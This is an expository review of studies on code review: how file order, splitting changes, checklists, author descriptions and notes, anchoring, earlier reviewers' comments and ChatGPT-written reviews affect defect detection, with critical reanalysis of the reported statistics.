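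Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. This is consistent with declining attention, although participants may have spent some of the extra time on the first file working out what the change was about. Most participants (73%) did not believe that file position had affected whether they found the discount defect. Developers in general may be more suspicious of file order. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, nearly two-thirds worried that the default order might make them miss bugs.

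*Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examines where alphabetical order places the most important files in code reviews for IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used programming tool. Bagirov and colleagues identified the files that required the most attention from reviewers and scored each ordering by how close to the top these files came. One score was the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first such file, so third place scores 0.33. Sorting files by the size of the edit placed the important ones earlier than alphabetical order did, which could help a reviewer with limited time. But a long edit needs more attention partly because there is more of it, and putting such files first does not necessarily help reviewers find more defects.

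File order could explain some of the size effect, because if detection declines down the list, a change with more files has more of its code in the part that reviewers neglect. However, Fregnan and colleagues found the order effect in a change of about 250 lines, well within the range that Cohen recommends. They did not vary the number of files, so we cannot tell from their data whether detection keeps declining up to the thirtieth file or levels off after the fifth.

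### Splitting a change

The usual advice for large changes is to split them. In di Biase and colleagues' *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), 28 developers and students reviewed edits to a small version of Pac-Man. One edit gave an enemy new behaviour. The other was a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. It moved a procedure common to all the enemies into one shared place. In earlier research, professional developers had said that a new feature and a refactoring are the hardest combination to review.

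Half of the participants received both edits in a single PR, and the other half received a separate PR for each. The edits totalled about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. The PRs had titles but no further explanation. Participants had already practised by adding three features to the game.

Splitting did not help reviewers find more defects. Out of a possible 42 each, the group with the single PR found 20 and the group with separate PRs found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Both groups took about the same time, with medians of 14 and 13 minutes, and understood the purpose of the edits equally well.

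False reports fell from six to one when the change was split into separate PRs. Di Biase and colleagues call this significant (p = 0.03), but they ran three tests on the reviewers' comments without correcting for multiple tests, and the most common correction would have required a p-value below 0.017. Reviewers of the separate PRs also suggested more improvements, 19 compared with seven, but the number varied so much from person to person that this difference too could be chance (p = 0.4).

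Screen recordings suggest why reviewers of the separate PRs made fewer false reports. They more often opened related files to see what called the edited code and what it depended on, and all but three did so repeatedly. The other group more often went straight from working out the purpose of the edit to judging whether it was correct. One person in that group complained that only a single class used a certain procedure, but other classes in the same family used it too, and looking at them would have prevented the mistake. The evidence is tentative because one researcher annotated the recordings and could presumably see from the screen which group each person was in.

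The experiment was also unlikely to reveal any benefit of splitting. The combined change was already small, at 100 lines, and only one participant found the third defect, so the comparison of detection rates depends almost entirely on the other two. With 14 people in each group, even a fairly large improvement could have been missed. An earlier user study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate, found that participants did better on review tasks when changes were separated, and took a similar amount of time.

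Moreover, both groups had to read the same 100 lines in one session. The experiment therefore tested whether separating unrelated edits helps, but not whether reviewers do better when they read code in smaller amounts with rest in between, which is the intended benefit of a size limit.

Splitting can also do harm if it separates parts that belong together. In the jEdit example, the author might submit the procedure that records column moves in one PR and the call to it in the next. The first reviewer sees a correct procedure that expects the old position and then the new one. Somebody else then reviews the call, which passes the positions in the wrong order. The diff doesn't show the procedure because it is now part of the existing code, so even a careful reviewer will notice the swap only by opening the other file.

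In Baum and colleagues' experiment, participants found an average of 3.2 of the nine defects in change A. Suppose the author splits this change, and reviewers then do as well on every piece as they did on the small change, where they found 76% of the delocalised defects and 50% of the others. They would find 5.0 defects. But if the split cuts through both delocalised defects, no reviewer has a fair chance to see them. If nobody finds either, the total would be 3.5, hardly better than without the split. The exact totals mean little because the rates come from a change with only three defects, but where the author splits a change could matter as much as whether they split it.

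The theory of reading order suggests that a procedure and the code that calls it should stay in the same PR, even if this makes the PR longer, while unrelated edits can go in separate PRs. Some large changes cannot be split well. An author who has to alter a procedure and 40 calls to it must choose between one long PR and several that make sense only together.

### Checklists and mental load

Reviewers who have to read a large change in one piece might still do better with help organising the work. Researchers later tested this with the same three jEdit changes and 70 Java programmers at an outsourcing company in India. One group reviewed without help, another used an 18-item checklist, and a third used a guided version that took them through the same items class by class and procedure by procedure. After each review, participants rated how demanding it had been.

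Most of the reviewers had little experience of code review. They found only 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in change A and 2.4% in change B. In change B, that is about one defect for every four reviewers. Detection was again lowest in the large changes, but here change B was much harder than change A, although it has half as many lines. This is another sign that complexity matters as well as length.

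The plain checklist seemed to help with change B, where those who used it found more defects per minute and reported a lower mental load. The guided version seemed to help only with the small change, and that advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for stress, review time and hours already worked that day. The guided version also added about half an hour to the session. With so few defects found and so many comparisons, any of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers had also made sure that at least one checklist item related to each planted defect, which gave the checklist an advantage it would lack in ordinary use.

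In the small change, reviewers who reported a higher mental load found more defects. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought overloaded reviewers would miss things. They concluded that inexperienced reviewers may have to work hard to find any defects at all. If so, a low rating could come from a reviewer who found the code easy to follow or from one who barely tried to follow it.

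## What reviewers use the author's description for

The PRs in the Pac-Man experiment had titles but no descriptions. In everyday review, authors can write a description, and reviewers often need one. At Microsoft, Bird and Bacchelli found that the main difficulty in code review is understanding the change.

Bird and Bacchelli watched 17 people from 16 product teams, mostly developers and testers, do a real review, then interviewed each of them. None of the prepared questions was about understanding, but participants kept bringing it up. One senior developer said the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change", and a tester said that understanding the code took most of the reviewing time. Others complained about scheduling and lack of time, but the researchers could always trace these problems back to difficulty with understanding.

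They then asked 873 programmers how much a reviewer needs to understand for each purpose of review. The programmers said finding defects needs the most understanding, slightly more than suggesting alternative solutions and much more than improving style and readability. Bird and Bacchelli think this explains why only 78 of the 570 review comments they classified (14%) concerned defects, most of them simple logic errors. A reviewer who doesn't understand a change can still ask for a better variable name. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on the programmers' opinions of how much understanding each purpose needs.

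An earlier study by Tao and colleagues, cited in *Not One to Rule Them All*, found that the reason for a change is the most important thing reviewers want to know, and that they rely mainly on the author's description to learn it.

### When reviewers read it

CodeFlow lists the description as a separate text file among the changed files, so reviewers can open it first or ignore it. Some of the reviewers Bird and Bacchelli observed read it thoroughly first, while others went straight to a particular changed file. Those who began with the description took noticeably longer to understand the reason for the change and write their first comment, and some of their comments asked the author to clarify that reason.

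Reviewers who read the description carefully were probably slower because they were often new to the files, not because of the reading itself. Interviewees explained that people who own the changed files often don't need the description, while people who are new to the files look there for "what was changed and why". In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review.

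Newcomers are also the least able to check the description, because they lack the knowledge of the code that an owner can compare it with. Some of the Microsoft developers did not trust descriptions to be complete. One said that people "can say they are doing one thing, while they are doing many more", a problem that has since turned up in changes by coding agents. In 20% to 40% of cases, reviewers talked to the author in person instead.

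Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, followed the review process more closely. Gullstrand Heander sat beside ten developers in one department of a multinational software company as they thought aloud through 34 reviews, which lasted from one to 75 minutes. The researchers divided the transcripts into 1,159 segments, each roughly a paragraph long, and sorted them by the question the reviewer was trying to answer.

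In 27% of the segments, reviewers were choosing a change to review and finding out who wrote it, for which part of the system, and why they wrote it. In the other 73%, they were analysing the change, one piece of code at a time. They worked out how each piece functioned, judged it, and decided whether to accept the change, reject it, comment or look for more information. The researchers compare this to a theory of how fire commanders make decisions. According to the theory, experienced people recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and take the first action that seems likely to work, rather than weighing up all their options.

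Reviewers need the description mainly while they are orienting themselves. The company used Gerrit, where the commit message explains the reason for the change. Many reviewers also opened the issue tracker, a separate database of reported bugs and planned work. One found the tracker useful because people differ in how much they write in commit messages. Another compared the purpose of a change with the code and remarked that the author now seemed to be doing "a bunch of other stuff" as well. A third recognised the author as a former owner of the testing system and reasonably guessed from that, rather than from checking the code, that there was no need to nag them to write tests.

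The 27% is a share of transcript segments, not of time, and it covers much more than the description. The study involved only ten people, in teams where reviewers generally trusted authors to deal with comments without another review. About three-quarters of the reviews ended in a vote for the change.

Knowing the purpose of a change might also help reviewers find defects by telling them what code to expect. According to *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), reviewers need an accurate mental model of the change, and developers build it by recognising the standard ways to achieve a goal in code. In the clinic example, a reviewer who knows that the program should now store reminder times in UTC will expect code that converts new bookings and code that converts old ones. If the author forgot the old bookings, the reviewer can notice the omission, which the diff does not mark because it shows only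 added and deleted lines and some unchanged lines around them.

### What reviewers still ask

A description cannot answer every question. *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) analysed 900 discussions from three large open-source projects, each beginning with a reviewer's question, and sorted the questions into seven kinds of information need. The two most prominent needs were to know whether a different solution would work and whether the reviewer had understood the code correctly. Reviewers also asked, for example, where else the program used a procedure or variable that the author had changed.

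An author would struggle to answer the two most prominent kinds of question in advance, because she doesn't know which alternatives a reviewer will think of or which lines he will misread. One of the paper's examples comes from OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services. The author had added a way to run jobs on Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. The unusually thorough description explained how the new code starts and stops jobs and where it keeps their files, and it listed four things still to do. One reviewer approved of the change but still had an "important question" about how each job would specify where its data came from and where the results should go.

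Pascarella and colleagues counted only the questions that reviewers asked, so their results can't show which information reviewers need most. If a description explains the reason for a change well, nobody asks about it, and that need isn't counted. Reviewers who misunderstand a change without realising it don't ask either. Those misunderstandings may matter more than the questions for a study of missed defects, because the author can correct a reviewer who asks. But the median wait for an answer was up to seven hours, depending on the kind of question.

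### Whether it changes where reviewers look

A description might also influence which files a reviewer looks at first. Developers at Microsoft told Bird and Bacchelli that they could respond better and faster when the author gave them context and direction. This influence is harder to find in records of what reviewers did.

*Not One to Rule Them All*, which also summarises the IntelliJ comparison of file orders, contains the most direct attempt. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues examined 23,241 PRs from 100 Java and Python projects on GitHub. For each PR, they looked at the order of one reviewer's comments in the first round of review. In 10,377 PRs (44.6%), the reviewer went back at least once to a file higher up GitHub's alphabetical list.

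They then tested whether these reviewers had started with the files most similar to the description. A language model converted the title and description into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and did the same for the edited lines in each file. A file counted as more similar the closer its list was to the description's. In 1,827 PRs, the comments ran strictly from the most similar file to the least similar. That is 17.6% of the reviews that departed from alphabetical order, or about 8% of all the reviews.

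Some of these reviewers may have been following the description, but chance could produce as many matches. In 1,546 of the 1,827 PRs, the reviewer commented on only two files. A random order of two files has a 50% chance of matching the order of similarity, and 33% of the two-file reviews matched. For three files, the chance is 17%, and 10% matched. The shares are probably below chance because a reviewer who goes back and forth between files breaks the strict pattern. A measure that allows for partial agreement should be less sensitive to this, but its average was close to zero, as it would be if reviewers had ignored the description.

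Even a clear match would be hard to interpret. The file most similar to the description is often the central file of the change, and a reviewer who knows the code could start there without reading the description. Reviewers may also comment on files in a different order than they read them.

### The recommended elements

The largest study of what authors put in their descriptions is by Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*. They collected 22 guides to writing descriptions, from companies such as Google and Atlassian and from individual programmers, and found eight recommended elements:

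- the purpose of the change
- the reason it is necessary
- an explanation of the edited code
- a link to the related entry in the issue tracker
- the type of feedback the author wants
- the order in which to review the files
- an explanation of how the author tested the change
- screenshots

They then used a language model, Llama 3.1, to look for these elements in about 80,000 PRs from 156 GitHub projects, and checked its labels against 100 descriptions that they had labelled by hand. When the model labelled a description as giving the reason for a change, it was right only 30% of the time, so they dropped that element from the analysis, although the reason for a change is what reviewers at Microsoft found hardest to understand. The researchers also left out screenshots, which make sense only for changes to what users see.

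The researchers estimated how the remaining six elements were associated with six outcomes: whether the project merged the PR, how long it stayed open, how soon a reviewer responded, how many comments it received, how many rounds of revision it went through, and whether anyone reopened it. They fitted two models for each outcome, one with only the elements and one that also controlled for factors such as the size of the change and the author's experience. The table shows the results for merging.

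| Element | Share of PRs | Odds ratio, no controls | Odds ratio, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the code | 55.4% | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| Purpose | 54.5% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Link to an issue | 45.2% | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Type of feedback wanted | 16.2% | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| Explanation of tests | 13.7% of PRs with tests | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Order of files | 6.1% | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Only the explanation of the code and the type of feedback had a statistically significant association with merging in both models. Neither odds ratio for file order was significant, although both were low. Many associations with the other outcomes were significant because the sample was so large, but most were negligible in size. Without controls, the six elements together explained less than 2% of the variation in any outcome and only 0.6% for merging, far less than differences between projects explained.

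The exception was stating the type of feedback wanted. Pirouzkhah and colleagues describe PRs that did so as "64-72% more likely to be merged", but these are increases in the odds, not in the probability. In their model without controls, a PR in a typical project with none of the six elements has odds of 1.28, which is a 56% chance of merging. A PR that states only the type of feedback wanted has odds 1.65 times as high, or 2.10, which is a 68% chance. That makes it 21% more likely to be merged. In the model with controls, the chance goes from 81% to 88%, a relative increase of only 8%.

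These odds ratios may also be misprints. An odds ratio is the exponential of the model's coefficient, and the paper's coefficients for this element, 0.439 and 0.326, give odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.39. The reported odds ratios match the coefficients for every other element in the table. If the coefficients are correct, the association is smaller than the paper claims, and adding the controls weakens it instead of strengthening it.

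The association may not be causal. Authors were more likely to state the feedback they wanted when the PR was large, had many commits or came from a core member of the project. The model for merging controls for all three, but not for everything that makes an author easy to work with. Someone who asks for a particular kind of feedback is probably paying attention and willing to revise the code. PRs with such a request also took longer to get a first response and to close, and received more comments. Pirouzkhah and colleagues suggest that the request leads to a deeper discussion, but authors may also ask for specific feedback when a change is difficult and would need more discussion anyway.

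The labelling does not distinguish between kinds of request. "Please try to break the conversion of old bookings" and "I only need a quick check of the names" both count as stating the type of feedback wanted, but a reviewer who does as the author asks will look much harder for defects after the first request.

### What developers say they value

Developers value descriptions more than one would expect from the GitHub data. Pirouzkhah and colleagues also surveyed developers online, and 60% of the 57 who gave valid answers considered descriptions very or extremely important when reviewing. Only 3% considered them not at all important. Respondents said descriptions help them understand a change, find the relevant parts of complex code and review more efficiently. They also valued descriptions as a record for later programmers, a benefit that none of the six outcomes would measure.

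Developers most often found the purpose, the reason and the link to an issue important. They least often cared about the type of feedback wanted and the order of files. However, the purpose had almost no association with merging, and the element most strongly associated with merging was among those developers valued least.

These findings are compatible, because a statement of purpose could help a reviewer understand a bad change well enough to reject it. But the survey is small. The researchers recruited through groups on sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn, 81% of respondents were in Europe, and people who care about descriptions were probably more likely to answer.

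### Why faster merging is not better review

None of the six outcomes measures how many defects reviewers missed. This is the study's main limitation on the question of whether descriptions help reviewers find bugs, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Suppose a good description helps a reviewer discover that the clinic's new program corrupts old bookings. She writes several comments, the author revises the code twice, and the PR stays open for another week. Most of the outcomes would look worse than if the description had been vague and the reviewer had noticed nothing.

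The guides also leave this out. Pirouzkhah and colleagues report that Google says a well-written summary improves the chance of quick acceptance, and that Atlassian recommends detailed descriptions because they save reviewers time.

According to Pirouzkhah and colleagues, earlier studies mostly measured the length of the description rather than its content. One found no significant association between length and merging. Another found that PRs with longer descriptions stayed open longer, and that length was the most influential factor, accounting for 46.3% of the variance. That figure is hard to reconcile with the tiny share that the six elements explain, unless it is a share of what the model explained rather than of all the variation in delay. Longer descriptions may not cause the delays, either. In the 2026 study, PR authors were more likely to write a description when the code was complex,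 and more likely to state the purpose when the change was large, and such changes take longer to review anyway.

The evidence on templates is similar. Since 2016, GitHub projects have been able to pre-fill the description box with a form that has headings for details such as the purpose and the tests. When researchers counted, only about 1.2% of projects used one. Those that did had fewer duplicate PRs, shorter reviews and fewer review comments. Reviewers may have found their questions already answered, or they may have seen a tidy description and decided they didn't need to look closely. Authors also leave headings blank often enough that Al Safwan (2023), in *Toward Better Understanding and Documentation of Rationale for Code Changes*, built statistical models to predict which headings about the reasons for a change would stay empty.

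Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite earlier work that associates extra context with better code quality and faster merging. But that context can also come from issue trackers, documentation and other websites, so the benefit may not come from the author's description.

Their own data have other limits. The PRs date from June 2019 or earlier, before AI tools began writing many descriptions. The sample includes only projects in which outsiders submitted at least a third of the PRs, and outsiders may need to explain more than colleagues do. Authors also chose whether to write a description, and those whose code had more "code smells", patterns that often indicate poor design, were less likely to write one. If changes with descriptions turned out to have fewer bugs, the reason might be that careful programmers write both better code and better descriptions.

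Researchers have nonetheless linked other features of review to later defects. Pascarella and colleagues cite a study of Qt in which files examined by more reviewers were less likely to have defects after release, and another in which changes with few reviewers tended to need more bug fixes later. The same approach could compare changes with and without an explanation, though it would still have the problems of inferring missed defects from later fixes. An experiment with seeded defects would give clearer evidence if the experimenters gave every reviewer the same code and varied only the description.

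## Whether the author's explanation biases the reviewer

A reviewer who knows what a change is for can look for things the author forgot, but she may also check only what the author described and miss the rest. The debate over which happens began when reviewers in the Cisco study recorded far fewer defects in changes that the author had annotated.

### Annotated changes at Cisco

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author attached notes for the reviewers before the review began. Cohen wrote in AgileConnection that his Smart Bear team noticed this habit only during the study, named it "author preparation", and found the results completely unexpected.

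In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, Conley quotes the book's main finding. Reviews with at least one note from the code's author never had more than 30 defects per thousand lines, and the most common density was zero. Defect densities in reviews without notes were "all over the map".

The zeros are not surprising, since 61% of all the sampled reviews had no defects. The limit of 30 is more surprising. If the result comes from the 300 reviews that Smart Bear sampled, about 45 of them had notes. About 15 of those would have exceeded 30 if they had been like the rest, so luck is a poor explanation.

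Change size might explain the low density better. A single defect in 33 lines gives a density of just over 30 per thousand lines, so the limit means that reviewers found no defects in any annotated change of 33 lines or fewer. But authors have little reason to annotate a change that short. If they mostly annotated long changes, density would be low for the same reasons as in other long changes, whatever effect the notes had.

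The code's authors also chose whether to write notes. Conley describes author preparation as a modified procedure that the study tested, but according to Cohen, some authors did it on their own initiative. Those who wrote notes may have been more careful programmers, whose code had fewer defects to begin with.

### Cohen's two explanations

Cohen did not discuss change size or careful authors. He considered two explanations, which he called optimistic and pessimistic.

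Under the optimistic interpretation, an author who explains her code to a colleague has to go back through it, so she notices and corrects her own mistakes before anyone else looks. Reviewers find few defects because few are left.

In the pessimistic interpretation, the author's notes bias the reviewer. Cohen imagines an author who points out the line where she calls a certain procedure. The reviewer confirms that the line calls it, but never asks whether the program should. The review becomes a "matching game", and reviewers find few defects because they have stopped thinking.

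Either explanation would produce the same defect density. Suppose new code has 50 defects per thousand lines, as Cohen expects, and reviewers normally find 60% of them.

| | Defects present per 1,000 lines | Detection rate | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Author corrects half the defects while writing notes | 25 | 60% | 15 | 10 |
| Notes halve the detection rate | 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 |
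| Both | 25 | 30% | 7.5 | 17.5 |

In both the second and third rows, the team would see the density fall from 30 to 15, even though the number of missed defects halves in one and nearly doubles in the other. The last row shows that both explanations can be true at once. In that row, the notes make reviewers half as effective, yet slightly fewer defects would be missed, but only because the author corrected so much of her own code.

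Cohen chose the optimistic explanation after reading a sample of annotated reviews. In many of them, reviewers argued with the author's notes, or were clearly looking at other parts of the code and thinking about consequences elsewhere. According to the book, reviewers also often asked a question or started a discussion about a different line.

This is good evidence against the extreme version of the pessimistic explanation, in which reviewers stop thinking altogether, but weak evidence against a milder version. A reviewer who disputes one note may accept the next four without checking them. To show that notes did not make reviewers less careful, Cohen would have needed to compare how often reviewers raised such questions about similar code with and without notes. He also does not report how many defects authors corrected while writing their notes, which would have been direct evidence for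 his own explanation.

The conflicting accounts of the 300-review sample leave it unclear how many annotated reviews he read. Only 15% of the 2,500 reviews, or 375, were annotated. If all 300 came from those, he read four out of five of them, and it would be odd to sample that many instead of reading them all. If the 300 came from all 2,500 reviews, his conclusion may rest on only about 45 annotated ones.

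Conley finds the pessimistic explanation more convincing. When somebody guides him through code, he feels "in the passenger seat" and is less inclined to disagree with an explanation that sounds solid. This is only his own experience, but he also asks how often reviewers found defects in the lines that the author had annotated, which the book does not report.

The number of defects reviewers found in annotated lines could settle the question only if it were high, since the notes evidently would not have stopped them from looking there. If it were low, the author might have corrected those lines while explaining them, or the reviewers might have trusted her.

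The embedded-systems engineer Jack Ganssle accepted the optimistic explanation when he reviewed the book on its release. In *Code Inspection Book*, Ganssle (2006) reasoned that explaining something clearly to someone else makes the author think more deeply and find her own problems. However, he could not tell from the book how annotating differs from writing decent comments in the code. Cohen's article clarifies that the notes were addressed to the reviewers and were not part of the code. Even so, if the benefit comes from explaining, an author who writes good comments in the code may already have had most of it.

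### An experiment that would separate them

To isolate the effect on reviewers, experimenters have to prevent the author from correcting anything. They could take a change of about 250 lines with eight planted defects and have someone write the notes without revising the code. A random half of the reviewers would receive the change with the notes, and the other half would receive it without them. Since both groups would review the same code, a lower detection rate in the group with notes would mean the notes made reviewers worse at finding defects.

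The notes would be difficult to write because a writer who spots a planted defect will probably mention it, and one who knows where the defects are may avoid discussing those lines. One solution is to write the notes for a correct version of the code and plant the defects afterwards. The notes would then describe what the code is supposed to do, like those of an honest author who doesn't know she has made a mistake.

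Notes of this kind could also help reviewers. In Fregnan and colleagues' discount code, a note listing the eligible membership levels could help a reviewer notice that the code omits one. With only a note such as "this part calculates the discount", the reviewer would have nothing to compare with the code. The experimenters should include both kinds of note and report their results separately, because a single average could hide a benefit from one and harm from the other.

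They could also test where any harm occurs by writing two sets of notes, one explaining the lines that contain the first four defects and the other explaining the lines that contain the last four. For each defect, they could compare reviewers who had a note on the lines containing it, reviewers who had notes only on other lines, and reviewers who had no notes. If reviewers only check that the code matches the explanation, they should miss more defects in the lines with notes. If they treat the notes as a list of the parts worth reading, they should miss more defects in the lines without notes.

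The optimistic explanation needs a separate test with authors. Half would write notes on their own code before submitting it, and the other half would spend the same amount of time rereading it. The experimenters would then compare how many known defects each group corrected, to see whether explaining the code helps more than rereading it.

Such an experiment would need about 170 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 35% in the share of reviewers who find a given defect. Including several defects per reviewer would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because a reviewer who finds one defect is more likely to find the next. For comparison, Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order had 106 usable participants.

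The closest experiments gave people a difficulty score, another reviewer's comment or an AI-written review instead of an author's notes. They show how information from someone else can affect a person reading code. The important result in each is whether people became worse at finding defects that the information didn't mention.

### Difficulty scores and anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards information they were given beforehand. In a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. The number influenced their estimates even though it was irrelevant to the question. An author who calls her change "a trivial fix" might anchor a reviewer in a similar way.

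Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020), in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, tested whether a number can anchor people's opinions of code. They gave master's students in software engineering three short Java procedures, each with an invented "understandability" score from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Both groups saw the same code, but one saw a 4 beside all three procedures and the other saw an 8. When students asked about the metric, the instructor told them that experts had developed it.

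The students then rated the code themselves. Among the 43 with complete data, those who had seen a 4 gave an average rating of 5.1 per procedure, and those who had seen an 8 gave 6.9, a large difference of 1.3 standard deviations.

The students' performance did not seem to change. Both groups averaged 0.37 out of 1 on a score that combined correctness and speed. The experimenters had warned them that the code might contain bugs and gave them five inputs for each procedure. For each input, students had to work out what the code would return and what it should return according to its documentation. This resembles part of a reviewer's work, because a bug appears as a difference between the two answers.

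The combined score could still hide a change in how people worked. It multiplies the share of correct answers by a measure of speed:

score = (correct answers ÷ 30) × (1 − time ÷ time of the slowest participant)

A participant who answers everything correctly in 60% of the slowest participant's time scores 0.4, and so does one who answers half correctly in 20% of that time. If the low number had made students faster but less accurate, the two effects could have cancelled out in the score. With 43 people, the result is also compatible with a moderate effect in either direction (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.62 to 0.61 standard deviations).

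More importantly, the students had to trace particular inputs through the code even if they thought it was easy, whereas a reviewer chooses which inputs to consider and when to stop. If a reassuring description does harm, it probably does so by influencing those choices, most of which the students didn't get to make.

A later experiment was closer to how a reviewer encounters a description, because participants got the information before they saw the code. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, recruited 206 students and 50 professionals, including six researchers. Everyone read a short description of the task. One group's description included an expert system's rating of the code's difficulty as 3 out of 10, another group's included a rating of 8, and a third group's had no rating. Each person then rated either an easy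 procedure or a hard one.

The rating participants saw again influenced their own, though less than the actual difficulty of the code did. The effect did not differ significantly between students and professionals. Students gave the hard procedure an average of 4.7 after seeing a 3, 5.3 after seeing no rating and 6.2 after seeing an 8. For the easy procedure, the averages were 2.6, 4.0 and 3.3, so students who had seen no rating found it hardest.

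This experiment provides no evidence about bug detection, because the code was described as "fully functioning and bug-free" and participants only had to rate it. Wyrich and colleagues assume that actual understanding was unaffected, as in the earlier study, but they did not measure it.

Together, the two experiments make it likely that an author can influence how difficult a reviewer thinks a change is. They don't show that the reviewer's opinion of the difficulty affects what he finds. It might affect how long he spends on the review, and in the jEdit experiment people who spent longer found more of the delocalised defects.

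### Comments from an earlier reviewer

Reviewers usually see each other's comments as soon as they are posted. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether a comment about one kind of bug makes the next reviewer overlook other kinds. It is the only one of these experiments designed to measure how well reviewers find defects that the information they were given did not mention.

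The 85 participants, most of them professional programmers, each reviewed one of two changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the participants saw a comment from an earlier reviewer pointing out one of the two similar bugs. The experimenters counted how many people found the second bug of that type and how many found the bug of the other type.

In the first change, the comment was about a missing check for null, a special value that means "nothing here" and can crash a program that needs data. Programmers often don't check a procedure's inputs for null because they expect the calling code to have done so. In the second change, the comment was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the code returns the wrong answer.

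| | With comment | Without comment |
|---|---|---|
| First change: second bug of the same type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: bug of the other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: second bug of the same type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: bug of the other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Reviewers who saw the comment about null were about five times as likely to find the other missing check. Spadini and colleagues write "12 times more likely", but 12 is the odds ratio. The comment about a corner case had no clear effect, perhaps because reviewers already look for corner cases.

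In both changes, reviewers who saw the comment found the other type of bug less often, but neither difference was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments work as reminders and don't distract reviewers from other bugs. They add that the same proportions would show a negligible effect at most, even with ten times as many participants.

That is too confident, because the experiment was too small to confirm or rule out a fall from 82% to 67%, which would matter to any team. Across the two changes combined, the odds of finding the other bug were about 36% lower with the comment, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 75% lower to 64% higher. The data are compatible with a serious distraction, no effect or some benefit.

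Both changes came with tests written to look like the author's. Afterwards, the experimenters showed participants the bugs and asked why they had missed them. One of the main reasons participants gave for missing the corner case in the first change was that they had assumed the tests covered all such cases. This hints at something close to what Cohen feared, with reviewers relying on the author's evidence instead of checking the code. But people are not always good at explaining why they overlooked something, and nobody reviewed the same code without the tests.

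A comment from another reviewer also differs from an author's note because it points out a mistake in the code, which gives the reader a reason to be suspicious. An author's note usually explains why the code is right. Reviewers could therefore benefit from other reviewers' comments and still be misled by an author's note.

### A review written by ChatGPT

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave developers a complete review to start from, written by ChatGPT Plus, which then ran GPT-4. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the human reviewers' reactions are more relevant now than the model's performance.

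The analysis covers 72 reviews by 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals. They reviewed small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, in which the experimenters had planted 48 issues. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, and the rest were functional defects. In a third of the reviews, the developer worked without help. In another third, they started with ChatGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. In the rest, they started with a review that the experimenters had written to list every planted issue and had passed off as automatic.

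Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, but its reviews did not help them find more of the planted issues. They found a median of 50% both with ChatGPT's review and without any help, even though its reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. For example, ChatGPT missed a bug that made a number conversion program use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

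Tufano and colleagues conclude that the supplied review biased the developers, who added hardly any planted issues to those already on the list. The figures give this some support. If developers could find half of the issues by themselves, and were just as good at finding the ones ChatGPT had missed, they should have added half of the remaining 58% to the 42% they were given, for a total of about 71%.

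That calculation assumes that the issues ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find than the others. If ChatGPT instead found only issues that a developer would have noticed anyway, developers with and without its review would both find those 42% and the same other 8%, reaching 50% without any bias. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to compare how often each group found the issues that ChatGPT missed.

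Tufano and colleagues also found that developers who worked without help commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's reviews, although individual reviews covered a similar number of lines. The researchers infer that developers focused on the places ChatGPT had pointed to. But several developers received the same review of the same program. If they kept most of its comments, they would comment on many of the same lines however carefully they read the rest of the program.

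Developers who were given ChatGPT's review still looked for other problems. Their final lists had 11.8 issues on average, of which 7.1 came from ChatGPT and nearly five were their own. Without help, developers reported 7.7. The longer reviews were not necessarily better, because two outside developers rated the issues that ChatGPT had added beyond the planted ones as the least severe.

The developers who received the complete list kept almost all of it, but they were no faster than those who worked without help. The researchers explain that people still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. This is evidence that people don't accept a review simply because a machine wrote it. But the list was correct, so the experiment could not show whether the developers would have caught a false statement.

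### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to delay the information. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an AI system's review only after the human reviewer has submitted her own comments. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) also recommends using AI review as an extra check on top of human review, because the two find different things. ChatGPT-4 Turbo, also now out of date, suggested only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had requested in 179 PRs, but about 40% of a sample of its other comments were meaningful. Neither paper tested whether the delay improves detection.

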